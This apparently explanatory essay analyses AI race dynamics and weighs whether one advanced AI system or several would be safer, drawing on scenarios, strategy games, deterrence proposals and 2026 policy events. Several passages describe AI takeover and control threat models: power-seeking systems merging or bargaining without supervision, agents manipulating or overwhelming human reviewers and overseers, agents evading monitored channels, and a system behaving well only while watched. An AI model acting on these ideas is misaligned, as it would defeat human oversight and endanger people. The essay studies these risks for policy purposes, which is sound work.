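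A self-assessment of the scenario's 2025 predictions, made in early 2026, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. If that pace continued, the scenario's endings would diverge about 46 months after publication instead of 30, in early 2029. An acceleration like the one METR later measured at Anthropic would bring that date forward. The assessment covers only the scenario's early months, before any system in the story can strike a deal with a rival, so it is not evidence for or against a merger.

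In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They arranged the scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. In the Centre's online version, *The future of AI*, concentration ranges from a single dominant actor to several competitors. Because the scenarios were set up partly by varying the number of leading developers, the mix of unipolar and multipolar futures among them doesn't show which is more likely.

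In the scenario "Plateau", developers run out of high-quality data, investment dries up and small, cheap models spread. The outcome then depends on one company's enormous final training run. If it disappoints, AI becomes an ordinary and widely available tool. If it succeeds, competitors hire the company's researchers and learn its methods, and an open-weight developer has a comparable model four months later. Outsiders remove that model's safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks leaves the world in what Özcan and colleagues call a "new digital equilibrium" of constant vigilance.

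"Big AI" describes a more concentrated industry. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, American companies have the best access to chips, and developers stop releasing their best models openly because they are concerned about liability. The established companies also control cloud computing and distribution, so newcomers cannot compete. One of the endings is the question of what would happen if even governments could no longer challenge these companies.

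| Scenario | What produces the ending | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Two rival systems agree on a joint successor | One AI system |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The leading company controls its system and makes a deal with the rival system | A small group of people |
| Plateau, training run fails | Progress stalls and cheap models spread | Many developers and users |
| Plateau, training run succeeds | Competitors copy the advance and safeguards fail | Many, under constant attack |
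| Big AI | Costs and control of chips keep newcomers out | A few companies |

*AI 2027* differs from "Plateau" and "Big AI" mainly in its assumptions about AI systems, and less in its account of the race. AI systems can merge only if they have lasting goals of their own and can bargain without supervision. In "Big AI", agents are very capable but still need human oversight, so companies remain the important actors.

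Events have already tested some of these assumptions. "Plateau" had investment drying up and progress levelling off by late 2026, but leading developers were then spending more than ever and METR found faster progress. "Big AI" had a few companies leading, which did happen, although open-weight models were still close behind theirs.

### Playing out the race

Strategy games can show how people act under a given set of rules, because players make the decisions that an author makes in a written scenario. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Three of the researchers ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

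Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In the game, this AI can be either a goal-driven agent or a collection of services like the one Drexler describes.

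Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise the usual result as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Several teams often reach the final technology on the last turn, which produces a multipolar outcome. Occasionally one side's advantage in cyber power is so great that it ends the game early. More often, one bloc leads in AI research and the other leads in cyber power and steals its secrets. This theft brings the follower level with the leader, as copying does in the growth model.

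The rules contribute to these ties. All teams work through the same set of technologies, a published breakthrough is available to everyone, and the facilitator can introduce an independent discovery. A fixed final turn also gives every team a reason to deploy whatever it has by then.

A tie is dangerous because each team rolls separately for the safety of its system, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two teams and 51 per cent with three. The rule that one unsafe system is enough assumes that safe systems cannot contain it. Whether they can is one of the main questions about a multipolar world.

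In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Under the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a follower would spend its time on defence instead. Attacking makes sense if the players believe they will lose everything once the leader succeeds, and the victory conditions given to the teams encourage this belief. Real governments might share it, but an attack would also put their cities and armies at risk.

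Agreements to slow down or develop the technology together were rare and often collapsed. After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheats. Some players might never have thought of cheating if the facilitator hadn't asked. Governments in the game also nearly always react too late, partly because the designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early.

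One result is harder to attribute to the rules. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the final technology a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. They may have acted differently than they would in reality, because a game has no real casualties and waiting would make the ending less exciting. Still, the result suggests that knowing the danger is not enough to make people stop when a rival is close behind.

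The evidence consists mainly of the facilitators' recollections. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, and report that patterns were "common" or "frequent" without counting how many games ended in each way. The same three people helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results, which they acknowledge as a source of bias. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on the game, cites the success of role-play forecasting in fields such as business and politics. Forecasters in those fields can compare a game with what later happened, which nobody can yet do for advanced AI.

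Facilitators could learn more by changing one rule at a time and counting how often each ending occurs. They might run some games without a fixed last turn and others without the secret invitation to break a treaty. If ties and broken agreements were just as common, the players' reasoning would be a more likely explanation. The designers added a new set of policy options in 2023, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those games out of their analysis and so did not compare the two versions.

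## Strategies that change how many systems hold power

In the Intelligence Rising games, one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending, so every extra system added to the danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, however, tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several advanced AI systems than with one. Most strategies for steering AI development make it more likely either that one system will hold power or that several will, so the choice of strategy depends partly on which is safer.

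### Whether several systems are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new power-seeking system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome because people would have capable advocates. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small states do in international politics.

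If ten systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If all ten would share any flaw, they are aligned or misaligned together, and the probability is 10 per cent. Developers who copy one another's training methods would probably end up closer to the second case. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike with scale, which also suggests that the systems' chances would not be independent.

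One aligned system may also be unable to protect people from nine others. The next table shows how the chance of having enough aligned systems changes with the number needed, assuming each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'.

| Aligned systems needed | Probability if each has a 10% chance | Probability if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
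| At least 2 of 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | almost 100% |
| All 10 | almost 0% | 35% |
| A single system, with no others | 10% | 90% |

When alignment is unreliable, ten systems are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems can hold off the rest, which is plausible if defence is easy. If any hostile system could kill everyone, all ten would have to be aligned, so a single system would be safer no matter how reliable alignment was.

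A world of several systems also lets developers correct mistakes, an advantage the table leaves out. If the first advanced system is flawed but cannot dominate, developers can study what went wrong and build a better one, but they would have no second attempt with a singleton.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars between AI systems could harm people even if many of the systems were aligned. They think having several systems is safer if such wars are rare, but they leave open how likely the wars are.

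*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, predicts disaster even if every system obeys its owner. As more people acquire self-improving systems, one owner may order a system to hide, build self-replicating factories, and strike before anyone else does. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with more players joining all the time. It suggests that a handful of governments could avoid disaster for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far. If each owner had a 1 per cent chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack each year would be about 9 per cent with nine owners and 63 per cent with a hundred.

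The post's argument assumes that a surprise attack usually works and that the preparations can stay secret. Other owners' systems would be looking for hidden factories, which need energy and raw materials. But an attacker would need to succeed only once, so if there were many owners, even a small chance of failing to detect each one's preparations could be too high.

AI systems might also combine against people by merging, and people would then depend on any of the merging systems that cared about them. The chance that ten independent systems include at least one that cares is also 65 per cent, though it might have too little influence over the merged system to protect anyone.

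### Keeping rivals close and defences strong

A leading system is less likely to defeat its rivals if they are close behind and can defend themselves quickly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automated tools that find and repair software flaws, so that defenders have a head start. They would also limit every project's access to computing power, make failed attacks damaging to the attacker, and keep each system unsure whether it is ahead. Systems with bounded utility functions would help too, because they would gain less from total victory.

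Some defences rule out many flaws at once. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps programs isolated from one another, so an attacker who breaks into one gains little access to the rest. Such proofs are practical mainly for small pieces of software, and they do not stop an attacker from bribing an employee.

Releasing a model's parameters openly keeps rivals close by letting them build on that model. Supporters argue that this prevents a few companies or governments from monopolising AI, and that the wider public finds flaws that a company's own testers miss. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on average, which suggests that open release does keep many developers near it. But it does not give them equal power, because a developer with the same model and a hundredth of the chips can run only about a hundredth as many copies.

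*Superintelligence Strategy* objects that open release also arms terrorists and criminals. It argues that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, contrary to the view that AI will favour defence. A developer that discovers such a danger after publishing a model cannot recall the copies. Open release could also make systems less independent. Ten systems built from one published model may share its flaws, which would bring the chance that at least one is aligned back towards 10 per cent.

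Model theft has a similar balancing effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a five-level cybersecurity scale on which AI companies are at level 2 or 3, while stopping the best-resourced states would take level 5. As long as a rival state can steal the leading model and has the skill to improve it, the leader will struggle to get far ahead. Better security would keep the model from criminals, but it would also help the leader get further ahead.

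A government could fund more projects to try to stop any one of them from getting far ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that this would make people safer overall, because more projects would make it harder to agree never to build power-seeking systems, and harder to find and disable any that somebody built. They favour having several systems only once at least one power-seeking system exists.

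### Governing groups of agents

Safety tests usually examine one model at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any task people routinely do. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it.

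A group of specialised AI agents can, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. Companies have a reason to build such groups because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. Common communication standards make it easier to combine agents.

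General ability could emerge without anyone noticing. Skills might accumulate gradually, or a better coordinating program might suddenly make existing agents far more capable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and to look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Part of the hypothesis is already out of date. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. Six months later, METR roughly estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was several times as long. A single general agent now seems more likely than it did then to arrive before a patchwork, but cheap specialists would still give companies a reason to use groups of agents.

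A proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind has four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would work in a controlled environment, with checks on everything that enters or leaves it. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record of its actions would let investigators trace harm to a decision. An agent that broke the rules would lose its reputation and access to work. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast, and taxes or limits would prevent any group from accumulating too much computing power.

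An agent would also have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-risk task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent earns 100 from cheating even if it is caught, and the overseer catches one cheat in five. The bond has to be more than 500 to make cheating unprofitable. If the agent can persuade the overseer to miss nine cheats in ten, the bond has to be more than 1,000. A bond also has little effect on an agent that expects to gain control of the whole market.

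The layers offer much more protection if they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each miss a tenth of attacks let through only one attack in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies on failures being largely uncorrelated, and that many of its parts do not yet exist.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions between agents but cannot easily read one system's thoughts. However, overseers can watch these transactions only when agents use the official channels, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. A different difficulty is that sellers in pricing experiments kept prices high without exchanging any messages that an overseer could have intercepted.

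Sealing the environment completely would also remove much of its value, because agents earn money by affecting the outside world. Yet every connection that lets them do so could let something harmful out. People could approve the important actions, but a capable group of agents might manipulate the reviewers or submit more actions than they can check. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, and so lose business unless customers pay extra for safety certificates.

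Somebody also has to run the identity register, the records and the circuit breakers. Whoever controls these protections could shut out competitors, and a group of agents that took over the protections could disable them or use them to attack others. A market with thousands of agents could therefore become unipolar if one party controlled its regulator. Several independent regulators would reduce this risk, although agents might move to the most lenient one.

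### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten sabotage to prevent one another from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state considering building superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished, so it would have little reason to start.

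The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. A state could then openly attack the computers that control a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Sabotage could make a project pointless just by delaying it. A project that was two months ahead and lost six would end up four months behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because AI projects are hard to protect. Spies can get into most companies' messages by exploiting a single unknown flaw in common software. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a company might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

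To keep the balance stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. An understanding not to fortify data centres would preserve each side's ability to attack, as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did for nuclear weapons.

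Evidence from the nuclear age is mixed. Mutual vulnerability may have helped prevent nuclear war, but states have often let a rival go ahead with a weapons programme they feared. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, then allowed China to test a bomb in 1964. A state that expects similar hesitation might decide that threats against its AI project are a bluff.

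*Against racing to AGI* warns of a larger problem if security improves. AI systems could repair software flaws and help guard data centres, leaving missiles as the only effective threat. A state might then attack a building because it mistakenly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there, and the conflict could become nuclear. The paper also points out that deterrence works only if each side already believes that the other is worried enough about AI to attack.

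Deterrence would probably work only temporarily, because it depends on finding very large data centres. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, and would be much easier to hide. Deterrence could still give people time to develop better safeguards, and *Against racing to AGI* describes it as worth examining for that reason, especially if a catastrophe or a decisive lead seemed imminent.

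### A joint project or a deliberate singleton

States could remove the reason to race by building the most advanced system together. One proposal, a "CERN for AI", is named after the European physics laboratory that many states run jointly. Members would share the costs and benefits and could watch one another's researchers from inside the project, so none would need to fear that another was using it to get ahead.

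*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both this idea and a national project to build superintelligence first, as versions of a "monopoly strategy". It mainly argues that a large American project would be visible to satellites, and that China would sabotage it rather than wait to accept American terms. This is a good argument against a project that excludes a major power, but a much weaker one against a project that includes them all, since a member that sabotaged it would be attacking its own investment.

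A joint project has a different weakness, which is that one member could copy the model for its own use. That member would then have everything the others had, plus any secret improvements of its own. The members could keep the model in a shared building and divide the access keys among themselves, but they would have to trust the people and machines that enforced the rules. They would also have to agree on what the system should do, and they could postpone that agreement only while the system was too weak to decide for itself.

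*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful, more ambitious sequence. The first people to control a very capable system would realise how dangerous it would be for many others to have one. They would declare a worldwide moratorium, offer to share the benefits, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient system to work out how to align an AI system with human values in general, and hand power to a system designed that way.

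The case for a singleton is that it could stop arms races and keep dangerous technology from spreading for as long as it lasted. If it were reliably aligned, people would no longer depend on a balance of power that one system's reckless owner could upset. Without competitors, it would also be easier to keep using quantilisers and similar designs.

The plan depends on the first group giving up more power than anyone has ever held. According to the post, people who run AI projects are likely to enjoy power and prefer their own values, which is a strong reason to doubt the post's own solution. Enforcing the moratorium might require breaking into rivals' computers and watching everyone who could start a new project, and a nuclear-armed state could respond with force. The result would also be hard to correct if the designers had misunderstood human values, because a dominant system could lock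 in their mistake.

A small group of governments might do better by acting together from the start. The post presents this as somewhat hopeful, particularly if the governments have similar values and come under political pressure beforehand. Each government would need to place less trust in the others than it would in a world with a hundred owners, and none would have to hand power to a single rival.

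### Slowing every developer together

A joint slowdown would give researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to respond. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a joint slowdown is also in each country's own interest, and gives these payoffs for a country with one rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

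A supporter of racing might assign a payoff of 4 to a country that races alone, and 2 to each country if both race. The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone because a decisive lead is hard to gain and keep, and the payoff when both race because a race makes people more likely to lose control. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. Racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. If racing alone is worth slightly less than joint restraint, say 2 instead of 3, a country does better to hold back as long as it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. Joint restraint and an open race would then both be attractors, and which one the countries reached would depend on what they expected of each other. An agreement could help each country expect restraint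 from the other, and inspections could reduce the gain from cheating.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states probably wouldn't keep to a voluntary pause, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. The paper also suggests keeping track of chips and using AI systems to inspect data centres without revealing trade secrets. Both could help with verification, but the inspection systems are still speculative.

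The form of the slowdown also affects how many systems hold power. If every developer went at half speed, a four-month lag would become eight months. Suppose an attack takes six months and a defence takes one. A follower four months behind has its defence ready after five months and survives, but at eight months behind it needs nine months and loses. The slowdown could also give developers time to prepare defences in advance, which might make up for the longer lag. A ceiling on capability would shorten the lag, since the leader would stop at the limit and the others would catch up.

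Support for a slowdown grew in 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first proposal and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. Evaluators can show how fast a company is moving, as METR did at Anthropic, but they do not slow it down.

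On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how capable systems may become or how fast companies may develop them.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from the two governments, except that Washington called the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems far beyond human ability. The US Treasury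 secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the two sides would advance the talks at Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims he gave included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control.

After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls for clear rules on which decisions people must make, because commanders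 under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The agreement might prevent an accidental war, but it does not restrict the development of more capable systems.

Other decisions point away from a joint slowdown. Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which would slow China and could lengthen the American lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, although the leaders expected to meet again in December. VOA reports that Trump said people had to be careful with the technology but opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

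The agreements of 2026 are therefore mostly about communication and oversight. A channel for reporting incidents could make it easier to negotiate a limit later, because each government would learn whether the other reported problems honestly. It would help much less in detecting a project that a government wanted to hide.

### Where the strategies conflict

Measures that stop a harmful system from dominating can also stop a well-aligned one from restraining it. Strong defences protect every system from attack, whatever the attacker's motives. Open release takes away a developer's lead even if that developer is careful, and limits on computing power could prevent an aligned system from growing strong enough to enforce a ban on weapons. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that readers who think one system would be safer should reverse the pair's recommendations.

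Suppose domination by an aligned system is worth 1, domination by a harmful system is worth 0, and a balance between several systems is worth 0.5. Preventing any leader from dominating is then the better policy if the leader has less than a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, and the worse one if the chance is higher. Governments would avoid this dilemma if they could tell which systems were aligned, but every developer has a reason to say that its own is. Tests cannot yet show which systems are aligned, because a capable system might behave well only while people are watching.

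One compromise would be to keep several systems in balance while alignment is unreliable, then build a joint successor once tests are good enough. If each system's owner independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to the successor, the chance that all agree is 73 per cent with three owners and 35 per cent with ten. A smaller group could agree more easily, but a leader would have fewer opponents to defeat before the agreement.

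Policies on secrecy conflict as well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to discourage attacks by keeping AI systems unsure which of them is ahead, but deterrence and joint slowdowns require states to know roughly how far each project has got. Inspectors could reveal less by reporting only whether a project had crossed an agreed limit, but rivals would still learn something from each report.

The strategies also differ in how easily people could reverse them. Governments can lift a pause or change a limit on computing power, but nobody can take back a published model or count on removing a singleton. It is unclear whether one system or several would be safer, which is a reason to try the reversible measures first. Protecting hospitals, power grids and water supplies is useful in either case, because it makes people harder to harm without making any AI system harder to shut down.
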